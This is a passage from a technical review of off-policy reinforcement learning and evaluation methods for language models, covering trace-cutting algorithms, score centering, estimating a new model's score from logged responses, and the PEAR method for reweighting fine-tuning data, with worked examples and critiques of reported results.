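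A single update is therefore biased towards the current value model, but repeated updates can remove the bias. When Q̂ equals π's true action values, each δ_t averages zero, so the estimate stays correct on average for any trace. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a discount factor γ below 1 and any trace between 0 and the token ratio, each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Text tasks usually don't use discounting, but values in a complete table would still become exact after at most T passes, with those for the last token becoming exact first. These guarantees assume exact averages and a table of values, while a language model would need a neural network to estimate the values.

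The value model is essential because, without it, multiplying each reward in the example by its cut ratios would give (1 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.29, which is below even β's score of 0.5.

Cutting also weakens the influence of later outcomes on earlier tokens. In the running example, c_t averages 0.7 under β, so the average product over ten tokens is 0.028. Tree backup uses π's probability of the recorded token as its trace, which averages 0.5 in the same example. It cuts even when the data is on-policy, with an average trace of 0.68, while Retrace's trace stays at 1. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) finds that Retrace avoids an exponentially large variance factor but its values converge somewhat more slowly, and that it cuts less than tree backup.

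*Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) points out that later ratios cannot restore a trace once it has been cut. If two ratios are 0.5 and 2, their product is 1, but Retrace caps each ratio at 1 and gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Capping the running product instead would give 1. The paper proves convergence for traces that depend on the whole past, including truncated importance sampling.

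V-trace needs only state values. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed it for a system in which many machines collect experience with slightly outdated policies while a central learner updates the model. V-trace moves the value of s_k towards

V̂(s_k) + Σ_t≥k (c_k × … × c_t−1) × min(C, ρ_t) × (r_t + V̂(s_t+1) − V̂(s_t))

where c_t = min(C′, ρ_t) and C is at least C′. The two caps have different effects. With a complete table of values, C′ affects only how fast learning proceeds, while C determines which policy's values it learns. That policy gives each token a probability proportional to min(C × β, π).

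In the example with C = 1, the tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 under π get min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 and min(0.5, 0.2) = 0.2, which rescale to 5/7 and 2/7. The resulting policy has a score of (5/7)² + (2/7)² = 0.59, between β's 0.50 and π's 0.68. This bias remains however long training continues, unlike Retrace's. It disappears once C reaches 1.6, the largest token ratio in the example.

### When a constant added to every reward changes the gradient

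Adding the same constant to every reward should not affect training, because it doesn't change which responses are better. With exact ratios, it has no effect on the expected gradient, since E_β[w ∇ log π] = 0. Han and Hu show that when truncation, masking or clipping replaces w with f(w), this expectation is generally no longer zero, so the constant changes the expected gradient.

Take the gradient for p, π's probability of opening with a, and cap w at 2. With the same derivatives of log π as before (1.25 for a and −5 for b), the average weighted derivative is

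(2 × 1.25 + 0.64 × 1.25 − 0.16 × 5 − 0.64 × 5) / 4 = −0.175

With the original rewards, the expected gradient is (2 × 1.25 − 0.16 × 5) / 4 = 0.425, compared with the true value of 0.6. Adding a constant k to every reward changes it to 0.425 − 0.175k. If rewards were 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, the gradient would be −1.325, so training would make the better opening less likely.

Han and Hu's remedy is to estimate a covariance instead:

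Cov_β(R, f(w) ∇ log π) = E_β[R f(w) ∇ log π] − E_β[R] × E_β[f(w) ∇ log π]

In the example, this is 0.425 − 0.5 × (−0.175) = 0.51 for every k. The cap still causes some bias, but the reward's zero point no longer affects the result. With exact ratios, the covariance equals the true gradient.

For whole-response ratios, a group-mean baseline is enough. The training system samples G responses to the same prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward. It then multiplies each difference by the weighted derivative f(w) ∇ log π, sums the products, and divides by G − 1 to get an unbiased estimate of the covariance. Dividing by G instead changes only the step size. Subtracting the mean weighted derivative as well would not change the estimate, because the reward differences sum to zero.

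For modified single-token ratios, the group mean is generally not enough, because the average weighted derivative depends on the prefix. Suppose the reward is 1 if the first token is a, whatever the second token is. Let q be π's probability of repeating a after a first a, currently 0.8. The true gradient for q is zero because the second token doesn't affect the reward.

With token ratios capped at 1, the average weighted derivative after an opening a is (1 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 5) / 2 = −0.375. After an opening b it is zero, because those responses do not depend on q. Half of the responses open with a, and subtracting the mean reward of 0.5 leaves +0.5 for each of them. The expected gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.375) = −0.094, which moves q towards β's 0.5 even though changing q does not change the expected reward.

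### Centering the gradient at each token

The correction is to subtract the average weighted derivative separately at each prefix:

f(ρ_t) ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) − Σ_v β(v | s_t) f(ρ_v) ∇ log π(v | s_t)

where ρ_v is the token ratio for v. The sum covers one vocabulary, so it is far easier to compute than an average over all possible responses. In the example it removes the −0.375 and gives the correct expected gradient of zero. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this method score centering. "Score" here is the statistical term for ∇ log π, not a model's expected reward.

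Their basic version uses no ratios at all, so f is always 1. They split the expected update at each prefix into two parts:

E_β[R ∇ log π] = E_β[R] × E_β[∇ log π] + Cov_β(R, ∇ log π)

The first part, called drift, trains π to imitate β whenever the expected reward is positive. Imitating a fixed teacher is stable, but here the sampler is an altered copy of the model being trained and receives its new parameters after each update, so the error can feed back into later updates. Group-mean baselines reduce drift but do not remove it, because some prefixes are more likely to lead to success than others.

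Score centering removes the drift, but the remaining covariance still depends on β's choices and continuations. The update therefore favors tokens that worked well for β, which may not be the ones that work well for π. Marek and Ryabinin recommend combining centering with capped or masked ratios when the policies may diverge widely. With exact token ratios, the centering term is zero.

Storing the sampler's full distribution for 1,024 responses of about 32,000 tokens each would take around 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and use the trainer's probabilities, rescaled, for the other tokens. In their tests, this performed as well as the full calculation, and total running time stayed within 1% of the other methods' running times.

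Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with samplers at several levels of numerical precision. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, even uncorrected training was stable. With an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit cache of earlier computations, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, truncated token ratios reached 12%, and every other method ended below 5%. In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B, the sampler received new parameters only every 64 steps, and score centering worked best when combined with truncated or masked ratios. They deliberately made these mismatches severe and used short responses because the best methods performed about equally under mild mismatch within the available training time.

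## Estimating a new model's score from another model's logged responses

Suppose a company has 5,000 responses from its current model β, each graded by a person or a checker. It wants to estimate how a new model π would score on the same prompts without paying for 5,000 new grades. Whole-response weights are usually too noisy for this when responses are long, so recent work looks for other ways to reuse the grades.

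Most of this work treats the whole response to a prompt as one action that receives one grade. Per-decision weights would not help, since the only reward comes at the end. The drawback of the single-action view is that there are astronomically many possible actions, and almost none occurs twice in the logs.

Language models also differ from the usual applications of off-policy evaluation, such as medicine, where trying out the new policy is expensive or dangerous. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that text is cheap to generate but expensive to grade. An evaluator can often generate π's response to every prompt and lacks only the grades.

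### Rankings of a few candidate responses

An early study, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), uses human rankings. For each prompt, β draws an ordered list of K different responses from L candidates, and a person ranks them by preference. The reward is 1 if β's first response is the person's favourite. The score of π is the probability that its own first response would be the person's favourite.

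Bhargava and colleagues compare three standard estimators. The direct method fits a reward model to the rankings and uses it to predict π's score. It needs no ratios, but errors in the reward model carry over into the estimate. Inverse propensity scoring is ordinary importance sampling applied to the whole list. The doubly robust estimator combines the two.

They also propose a ratio with less variance. The person's favourite depends on which responses are in the list, but not on their order, so the ratio only needs to compare how likely π and β are to produce that set of responses. The estimator, SetIPS, multiplies this ratio by the probability that π would list the favourite first. Suppose the list always contains the same two responses and the person always prefers one of them, *a*. β lists *a* first half the time and π 80% of the time. The ordinary estimate is 1.6 or 0, with a variance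 of 0.64, while SetIPS always gives the correct 0.8.

The printed formula for SetIPS is exact in this example but not in general. It divides π's probability for the favourite by π's total probability for the set. With candidates of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and lists of two, π produces the first two candidates in that order with probability 0.30 and in the opposite order with probability 0.21. The first candidate comes first in 58% of the lists containing these two, but the formula gives 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The paper's proof that SetIPS is unbiased fails for such lists. Adding up the list probabilities directly would fix the error.

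In simulations with seven candidates, the doubly robust version of SetIPS had the lowest error when the reward model had the right form. Ordinary weighting did worst when the list contained all seven candidates, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways. When Bhargava and colleagues added enough noise to the reward model's inputs, the direct method became the worst.

The test with real text used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular language models. Phi3 was β, and the targets were mixtures of Phi3 and Llama3. Ordinary weighting had the highest error at every list length, and SetIPS had the lowest for lists of more than two. Phi3 and Llama3 only supplied probabilities for the seven existing responses instead of writing their own, and the method rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. This removes the problem of unseen responses but not the effect of length,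 since a long response usually has a far lower probability than a short one.

### Plain weights on open-ended answers

Landesberg and Narayan tested the weights on free-text responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Llama 3.3 70B served as β. The targets were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a model set up to give unhelpful answers. GPT-5 graded every response, and its grades served as the true scores.

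| Target | Effective sample size, raw weights | After smoothing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% |
| Unhelpful model | 0.4% | 84.6% |

The first row is the most worrying. Changing the seed doesn't change any probability, so every weight should be exactly 1 and the effective sample size 100%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the shortfall to numerical differences and other inconsistencies in the service that computed the probabilities. Such errors would distort the other rows too.

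The self-normalised estimator ranked only 38% of model pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on a cheap automatic judge's score. This cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the share of correctly ranked pairs only to 47%.

These two results are compatible because nearly equal weights can hardly move the estimate away from β's own average reward. At an effective sample size of 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the weighted average differs from β's average by at most 0.22 standard deviations of the reward. Every target model therefore gets roughly β's score, and the error is small when the true scores are close together. The error figures also leave out the unhelpful model.

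Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage instead. Suppose π gives a group of responses a total probability of a, and β gives it b. They prove that the standard error from n logged responses is at least

σ × (a / √b) × √(1 + χ²) / √n

where σ² is the smallest variance of the grade for a fixed response in the group, and χ² measures how unevenly the weights are spread within it. For the three targets that differ from β, they chose groups with a = 0.9 and found b between 0.19 and 0.49. The factor a/√b is then only 1.3 to 2.1, but they report that the standard error rises by a factor of 24 to 61. Most of that must come from χ², which is the familiar problem of uneven weights. The bound also vanishes for a deterministic checker, because σ is then zero.

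Generating new responses worked much better. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the judge on a sample of GPT-5 grades for β's responses, then used it to score π's responses. This method ordered 94% of pairs correctly, averaged over all sample sizes and grading budgets. A doubly robust estimator that added the weighted logs did no better.

### Matching responses by meaning

A calibrated judge can still make different errors on π's responses than on β's. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use the logged human grades to correct it. They start with n graded responses from β, N ungraded responses from π, and a judge that scores both. Their estimate is the judge's average score for π's responses plus a correction:

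Σ_i v_i × (human grade_i − judge's score_i)

The sum runs over β's graded responses, and the choice of v_i determines the method:

- **Prediction-powered inference** sets v_i = 1/n. It is biased if the judge's average error differs between the two models.
- **The doubly robust estimator** sets v_i = w_i/n. On long responses nearly all the weights are close to zero, so in most samples the correction disappears and only the judge's score is left.
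- **OTROPE** chooses v_i by comparing the meanings of the responses.

OTROPE first converts each prompt and response into a vector, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds non-negative weights v_i, adding up to 1, that make β's weighted responses resemble π's as closely as possible. It measures resemblance by optimal transport, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. Because the weights are not fixed in advance, the exact solution assigns each of π's responses to its nearest graded response from β, and v_i is the share of π's responses assigned to response i. In practice, Xiang and colleagues use a smoothed version that spreads each of π's responses over several neighbours.

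For example, suppose the judge scores one graded response 0.2 too low and another 0.2 too high. If three quarters of π's responses are closest to the first and the rest are closest to the second, the correction is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.2 = +0.1. With equal weights, it would be zero.

The method needs no token probabilities, but it assumes that the judge makes similar errors on texts with nearby vectors. This is plausible for style but less so for mathematics, where two solutions may differ by one minus sign. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the responses vary in more independent directions. One term of the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of grades and d is roughly the number of those directions. With d = 5, halving that term takes 32 times as many grades.

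Xiang and colleagues tested the method on human preferences from two datasets, where the score was the share of comparisons that a model won. With a weighted combination of small models as the judge, the mean absolute errors were:

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (Chatbot Arena) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
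| Doubly robust | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

Plain weighting, included as a baseline, did worst. Xiang and colleagues lacked the token probabilities and estimated the likelihood ratios with a classifier, so this result does not show how exact ratios would perform. On RewardBench 2, OTROPE's errors varied much more between runs than the doubly robust estimator's, with standard deviations of 0.077 and 0.003 respectively for Claude. When simple word counts replaced the meaning vectors, OTROPE was still best or tied for best in three of four comparisons.

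Both the judge and the matching were needed to get a low error. In a further test on RewardBench 2 with 1,600 graded responses, the error was 0.256 with the judge alone, 0.258 with matching alone, and 0.071 with both.

### Smoothing the weights over similar sentences

Similarity can also make the ratios less extreme. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which a small policy chooses a prompt for each user and a fixed language model writes the text. The logs contain the prompt, the resulting sentence and the user's reaction.

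The plain weight here is π's probability of choosing the prompt divided by β's. The language model's token probabilities cancel because both policies use the same model, so the length of the sentence doesn't affect the weight. But with 1,000 prompts to choose from, β rarely chooses most of them, so a prompt that π favours can have a very large weight.

Kiyohara and colleagues replace this weight with the probability that π leads to the same sentence or a similar one, divided by the same probability for β. Suppose two prompts produce the same range of sentences, and β picks the first prompt 90% of the time while π picks it 10% of the time. The plain weights for the two prompts are 0.11 and 9, but the new weights are both 1. Treating more sentences as similar lowers the variance but increases the bias, because users may react differently to those sentences.

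The paper uses these weights to train a prompt policy, not to score a fixed one, so its results are only indirect evidence of how well the weights work for evaluation. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the method learned a better policy from 500 logged interactions than any baseline, including plain importance weighting, learned from 8,000. A second experiment generated film descriptions with Mistral-7B and used 50,000 logged interactions. The method's average improvement over using no prompt was about five times that of the other methods, but a model trained on film ratings simulated the users.

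### Simulating the target instead of weighting the logs

A response can't be treated as one action when the model's text changes what it sees next. For example, a shopping agent reads a web page, clicks, and reads another page. If π clicks somewhere else, the logged pages no longer show what would have happened. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) accordingly uses a single prompt as the unit of evaluation for offline benchmarks and a whole simulated interaction for tests with simulated users.

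Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train a world model, ADWM, on β's logs to predict how the environment responds. The new agent then acts in this simulation:

1. The world model represents the current page or message as a vector, and an adapter translates the vector into a form that π can read.
2. π chooses an action.
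3. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, generates the vector for the next page.
4. Two further components predict the reward and whether the episode has ended.

The estimate of π's score is the average total reward over many simulated episodes. It uses no likelihood ratios, but errors in the simulated pages can build up from one step to the next.

ADWM also steers each new page towards ones after which π's later actions would be likely. Liu and colleagues state that, with a perfect model of the logs and full-strength steering, this reproduces π's true distribution of episodes. Their formula multiplies the probability of a logged episode by π's action probabilities but never divides by β's, so the claim holds only if β chooses uniformly among its actions. On a real website, the page shown after a given history and click doesn't depend on which agent is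 browsing, so the steering introduces bias. It still improved the rankings. In a single run on the shopping task WebShop, removing it lowered the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.30.

The tests covered answering questions, science experiments, household chores and online shopping. Liu and colleagues created agents of different quality by replacing a share of each agent's actions, from none to all, with random ones. They then compared the estimated ranking with the ranking from real runs. The figures below are averages over six comparisons, with 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a completely reversed one.

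| Method | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ADWM | +0.82 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | +0.48 |
| Fitted Q evaluation (learned action values) | +0.10 |
| Direct method | −0.07 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | −0.61 |

The weighting methods failed even though they had β's actual token probabilities. With half of the actions random, the logarithm of the whole-episode ratio reached 18 to 35 in absolute value, depending on the task, and 35 corresponds to a factor of about 10¹⁵. The positive correlations for self-normalisation overstate how well it worked. Liu and colleagues trace them to ties that arose when tiny weights were rounded to zero.

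The evidence for ADWM is also limited. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five agents, and on one version of the household task the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Most of the agents were the same model with more or fewer random actions, and these are probably easier to rank than two competent models. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted scores are accurate.

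### Missing responses and missing probabilities

Every method that avoids ratios relies on an assumption about similarity where the logs have gaps. Suppose π refuses a type of request that β always answered. The logs contain no graded refusals of that type, so OTROPE would correct the judge using the judge's errors on answers. ADWM would have to predict a user's reaction to such a refusal without any examples in its training data.

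Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking for such a failure by grading about 50 to 200 of π's own responses and testing whether the judge's average error is zero. Their unhelpful model failed this test because the judge overrated it by 0.31 on average. The other three models passed.

Missing token probabilities are a more basic obstacle to weighting. Landesberg and Narayan report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let users score existing text with their chat models, and that they found only one hosting service for open models that offered this reliably. If β's probabilities are missing, another model can approximate them, as in some work on supervised data, but the approximation errors then affect every weight.

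### When users choose the model

Even with exact ratios, the estimate can be wrong if users chose which model to use. Suppose half of all coding tasks are easy and half are hard, but the logs don't record which. Models A and B are identical, and both solve 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. Users send 80% of easy tasks to A and 80% of hard tasks to B. Either model would solve 65% of all tasks, but A's logs show a success rate of 80% and B's show 50%. If we use A's logs to evaluate B, every weight is 1, so the estimate is 80%. The weights correct only for differences in how the models respond, so they don't remove the bias from A receiving mostly easy tasks.

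Statisticians call this confounding. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) show in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* how to avoid it with two other sources of data. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The other is replay, in which each model answers stored prompts again. The experiment supplies r(x, y), the average grade for response y to prompt x when users did not choose the model. A model's score is then the average of r over its replayed responses.

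This result does not require the logs, which can only make the estimate more precise. An evaluator could also average each model's grades in the experiment directly, but estimating r lets the evaluator use grades for one model's responses to help estimate the other models' scores.

The theorem assumes that a model's response depends only on the recorded input, that the interaction ends after one response, and that the experiment covers the kinds of responses that appear in the replay. It applies only to models that took part in the experiment, so extending it to a new model would require further assumptions.

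Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of combining the data, none of which used likelihood ratios of responses. One benchmark had 20 models summarise 48 news articles, with simulated user choices. The measure was regret, the average reward lost by not recommending the best model for each article. With 2,000 logged grades, the results were:

| Data used | Regret with 20 randomised grades | Regret with 200 randomised grades |
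|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| Logs only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The logs helped when randomised grades were scarce, but once there were 200 grades, the experiment alone was slightly better. Confounding had little effect here, since the logs alone did as well as the pooled data. The effect could be much larger or smaller in real use, because the benchmark's designers chose how strongly users' preferences influenced the choice of model.

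## Reweighting supervised fine-tuning data

Likelihood ratios that are too noisy to estimate a model's score may still help weight its training data. Zhang and colleagues use them in PEAR, a method for fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning. Developers often train reasoning models in these two stages and choose the fine-tuning method that scores best after the first. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher score at that point does not always lead to a higher score after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10% of logic puzzles after plain supervised fine-tuning and 37.5% after a variant that trained only on tokens to which the model already gave high probability. After identical reinforcement learning, both versions solved 42.5%.

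They attribute this to continuations in the data that the model would not write itself. Suppose the behaviour policy β usually follows token A with B and C, but the target policy π rarely does. Training π to choose A on such a response prepares it for a text it will seldom produce on its own. PEAR therefore gives a token less weight when π assigns low probability to what follows it in the response.

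### How PEAR calculates its weights

For a response of T tokens, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute each token's log-ratio, log π − log β, and clip it to between −0.08 and 0.3.
2. Add up the clipped log-ratios over part or all of the response.
3. Clip the sum to between −10 and 5, and exponentiate it to get the weight.
4. Multiply each token's loss, −log π(y_t | s_t), by its weight, and add up the results.

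PEAR has three versions, which differ in the second step. The whole-response version adds up all T log-ratios and gives every token the same weight. To weight token t, the suffix version, the default, adds up only the log-ratios after t and applies a discount of 0.999 for each remaining token, so the unclipped weight is 0.999^(T−t) × ρ_{t+1:T}. The block version divides the response into short blocks and gives every token in a block the discounted suffix weight that starts after the block's last token.

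In these formulas, π is the model being trained, so the weights change during training. β's probabilities are fixed and need to be computed only once. The loss already requires π's probabilities, so the weights add little computation. PEAR treats each weight as a constant when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the continuation less likely, which would shrink the weight without improving any prediction.

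### What the weights mean on filtered data

On unfiltered data, exact suffix weights would leave the expected loss unchanged, because a token's loss depends only on the text up to that token and the ratios for later tokens average 1. Exact whole-response weights would make the expected gradient zero.

PEAR's main experiments use filtered data, in which a checker has confirmed every final answer. This changes the average weight. With R equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise,

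E_β[ρ_t+1:T | s_t, y_t, R = 1] = E_β[ρ_t+1:T R | s_t, y_t] / E_β[R | s_t, y_t]

= Q^π(s_t, y_t) / Q^β(s_t, y_t)

The average suffix weight is π's chance of success from that point divided by β's. In the two-token example, it is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 when the first token is a and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 when it is b.

Filtering already favours tokens that worked for β. After a given history, token v appears in the successful responses in proportion to β(v | s_t) × Q^β(s_t, v). Multiplying by the average suffix weight replaces Q^β with Q^π. Plain fine-tuning on filtered data teaches π to choose tokens as β does when β succeeds, while suffix weights favour those of β's tokens from which π itself could succeed. The histories and the token choices being reweighted still come from β, and the update lacks the prefix ratio ρ_1:t found in the true policy gradient.

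The whole-response weight supplies all three factors: history, choice and outcome. For one prompt, let J(β) be β's success rate. Then

E_β[w ∇ log π(y | x) | R = 1] = E_β[w R ∇ log π(y | x)] / J(β) = ∇J(π) / J(β)

This is the gradient of π's success rate, divided by a constant that differs between prompts but doesn't depend on π. If the dataset keeps every success from an equal number of attempts per prompt, prompts that β solves more often contribute more responses, which cancels the constant. If it keeps the same number of successes per prompt, prompts that β solves less often have more influence.

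The running example shows how much the choice of weight matters. The filtered data contain aa and ba equally often. The probability that π opens with a is p, currently 0.8. Suppose training changes only p and recomputes the weights as p changes. A positive gradient means training raises p.

| Weight on the first token | aa | ba | Expected gradient for p | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
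| None | 1 | 1 | −1.88 | p falls to 0.5 |
| Token ratio | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | p never changes |
| Suffix ratio | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 | p settles at 0.8 |
| Whole-response ratio | 2.56 | 0.16 | 1.2 | p rises towards 1 |

The token and suffix ratios are equal here only because p is 0.8. If p started at 0.5, the suffix ratio would raise it to 0.8, while the token ratio would leave it at 0.5. Only the whole-response ratio leads to the best policy, which always opens with a, and only if the weights are recomputed during training. If the weights stayed fixed at 2.56 and 0.16, training would stop at p = 0.94, the share of π's original successes that open with a.

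### Results after reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues generated about 100,000 correct responses with Qwen3-8B for logic games, and another 100,000 for 33,400 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned several smaller or less trained models on them for one pass through the data. Each model then went through the same training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Average accuracy on the mathematics tests was:

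| Qwen3 base model | Plain fine-tuning | Token ratio | PEAR, suffix version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| 1.7B | 23% | 18% | 26% |
| 4B | 39% | 38% | 44% |
| 8B | 36% | 30% | 41% |

PEAR gained three to five points over plain fine-tuning at every size. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the weaker token-ratio results that a weight should account for the future, not just a single action. The running example supports this, since its token ratio gives no information about the first token. But the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Clipping keeps the token weights between 0.92 and 1.35, so this training was very similar to plain fine-tuning, yet it scored six points lower than plain fine-tuning on the 8B model and five points lower on the 1.7B model. Unless training is unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights, some of these differences could be chance,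 and PEAR's gains are no larger. The 8B model also scored below the 4B model after plain fine-tuning, which suggests that the 8B baseline could have been better.

The gains were larger on Enigmata, a set of generated puzzles. Here the models went through reinforcement learning on different games from those used for fine-tuning:

| Qwen3 base model | GRPO only | Plain fine-tuning, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
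|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| 4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| 8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

PEAR also helped outside mathematics and puzzles. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, the 0.6B model scored 58% after PEAR and then GRPO, compared with 37% after plain fine-tuning and then GRPO.

Results on SynLogic, the other set of logic games, were less consistent. For the 1.7B model, the two PEAR runs in the detailed results solved 45% and 22.5% of the puzzles after GRPO. Plain fine-tuning reached 30%, and fine-tuning with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model reached about 43%. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be with 80 test puzzles. On a test that size, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 5.6 points.

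The same model and games provided a comparison of PEAR's versions. Pass@8 is the chance that at least one of eight responses is correct.

| Version of PEAR | Single response | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix, each token separately | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Suffix, blocks of 4 | 60.0% | 83.75% |
| Suffix, blocks of 8 | 68.75% | 77.5% |
| Whole response | 57.5% | 67.5% |

The whole-response version beat the default by 12.5 points on single responses, although its ratio multiplies the most terms. This result fits the derivation above, because only the whole-response weight gives the gradient of π's success rate. The derivation doesn't explain why blocks did even better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blocks balance detail against noise, and they recommend using them by default.

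Results improved further when Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the correct responses with 50,000 incorrect ones and subtracted the weighted loss on the incorrect ones, which makes them less likely. By the same derivation, the average of w ∇ log π over incorrect responses is −∇J(π) / (1 − J(β)), because raising the probability of failure lowers the probability of success. Subtracting this average therefore moves π toward greater success. In the example, the failures ab and bb both have weight 0.64 and give 0.5 × 0.64 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.64 × 5 = −1.2. Reversing the sign gives +1.2, the same gradient as from the successes.

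### How far the weights are from true ratios

These results show that PEAR's weights are useful, but the weights differ greatly from the ratios in the derivation, partly because of the discount. If π and β were identical, there would be no mismatch to correct, and every exact suffix ratio would be 1. But in a 5,000-token response, PEAR would still give the first token a weight of 0.999^5000, or about 0.007, and the last token a weight of 1. The last 1,000 tokens would carry 64% of the total weight.

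Clipping changes the weights even more. A token that is a thousand times less likely under π than under β lowers the weight by 8%, the same as a token that is 10% less likely. The weight therefore depends mainly on how many tokens are more or less likely under π than under β, and much less on how much their probabilities differ.

Clipping also lets one token raise the log-weight by up to 0.3 but lower it by at most 0.08. In the running example, it turns the log-ratios of +0.470 and −0.916 into +0.3 and −0.08, which raises their average from −0.223 to +0.11. With 50 tokens left, the exact suffix ratio has a median of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, while a typical PEAR weight has reached its upper limit of e^5, or about 148. Early tokens then get more weight than late ones, the opposite of the discount's effect. In general, this reversal happens when the average clipped log-ratio is above 0.001.

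Part of PEAR's benefit might therefore come from emphasising certain positions rather than from correcting the mismatch. A direct test would apply the discount alone, with every ratio set to 1, or assign each response's weights to the same positions in another response. The appendices contain neither test. They do contain results for different clipping ranges, where Pass@32 on the 1.7B model varied from 42.5% to 51.25% and was highest with the widest range. But Zhang and colleagues measured these scores before reinforcement learning, and their own results show that such scores predict later performance poorly.

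The whole-response version has no discount and gives every token in a response the same weight, so token position cannot explain its success, but response length might. If the clipped log-ratios average +0.01, a 100-token response gets a weight of 2.7, while any response longer than 500 tokens reaches the limit of 148. A comparison with weights based only on length would show how much length matters.

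Experiments with other models in place of β further suggest that the weights can be a rough measure of which responses suit π and don't have to be exact likelihood ratios. Zhang and colleagues calculated the weights as if a different Qwen3 model had written the data. The token probabilities of the best stand-in, Qwen3-32B, had a correlation of only 0.73 with those of the true source. The resulting 1.7B model nevertheless matched exact PEAR on single responses and came within a few points on Pass@8. Every stand-in beat plain fine-tuning, and the one with the lowest correlation, 0.66, did worst.

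### A baseline below the untuned model

PEAR's largest gains in mathematics were on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason from a larger model's responses. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, it averaged 1% after plain fine-tuning and GRPO, and 14% after PEAR and GRPO. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts rose from 2% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues attribute these gains to a larger mismatch between this model and the data, which gives PEAR more to correct.

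A baseline of 1% is surprisingly low for this model. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as the starting point for reinforcement learning, and it averaged 21.7% over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 before any further training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model averaged 1% on those two competitions with plain fine-tuning and 14% with PEAR, so both versions scored lower than the untuned model.

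The comparison is inexact because Hu and colleagues averaged 32 responses per problem instead of 64 and may have used different sampling settings. A limit on response length could greatly affect the score of a model that writes long solutions. But PEAR and plain fine-tuning were tested the same way, so settings alone cannot explain the gap between 14% and 1%. Most likely, fine-tuning damaged skills the model already had, and PEAR limited the damage. That would still be useful, but it is different from raising the original model's score by 13 points. For the other three models in that comparison, PEAR's average gain was four to six points.

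### Other ways to weight the fine-tuning loss

Several other methods multiply the fine-tuning loss by a probability ratio or a similar factor, but most don't correct for the data's source. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) proposes importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT), which is the closest to PEAR's whole-response version. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which uses the model's own token probability as the weight. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with an earlier version of itself. *DRIFT* (Mu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates weights from rewards alone.

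| Method | Weight | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| PEAR, suffix | π / β after the token, clipped and discounted | Tokens from which π could succeed |
| PEAR, whole response | π / β, clipped | A higher success rate for π |
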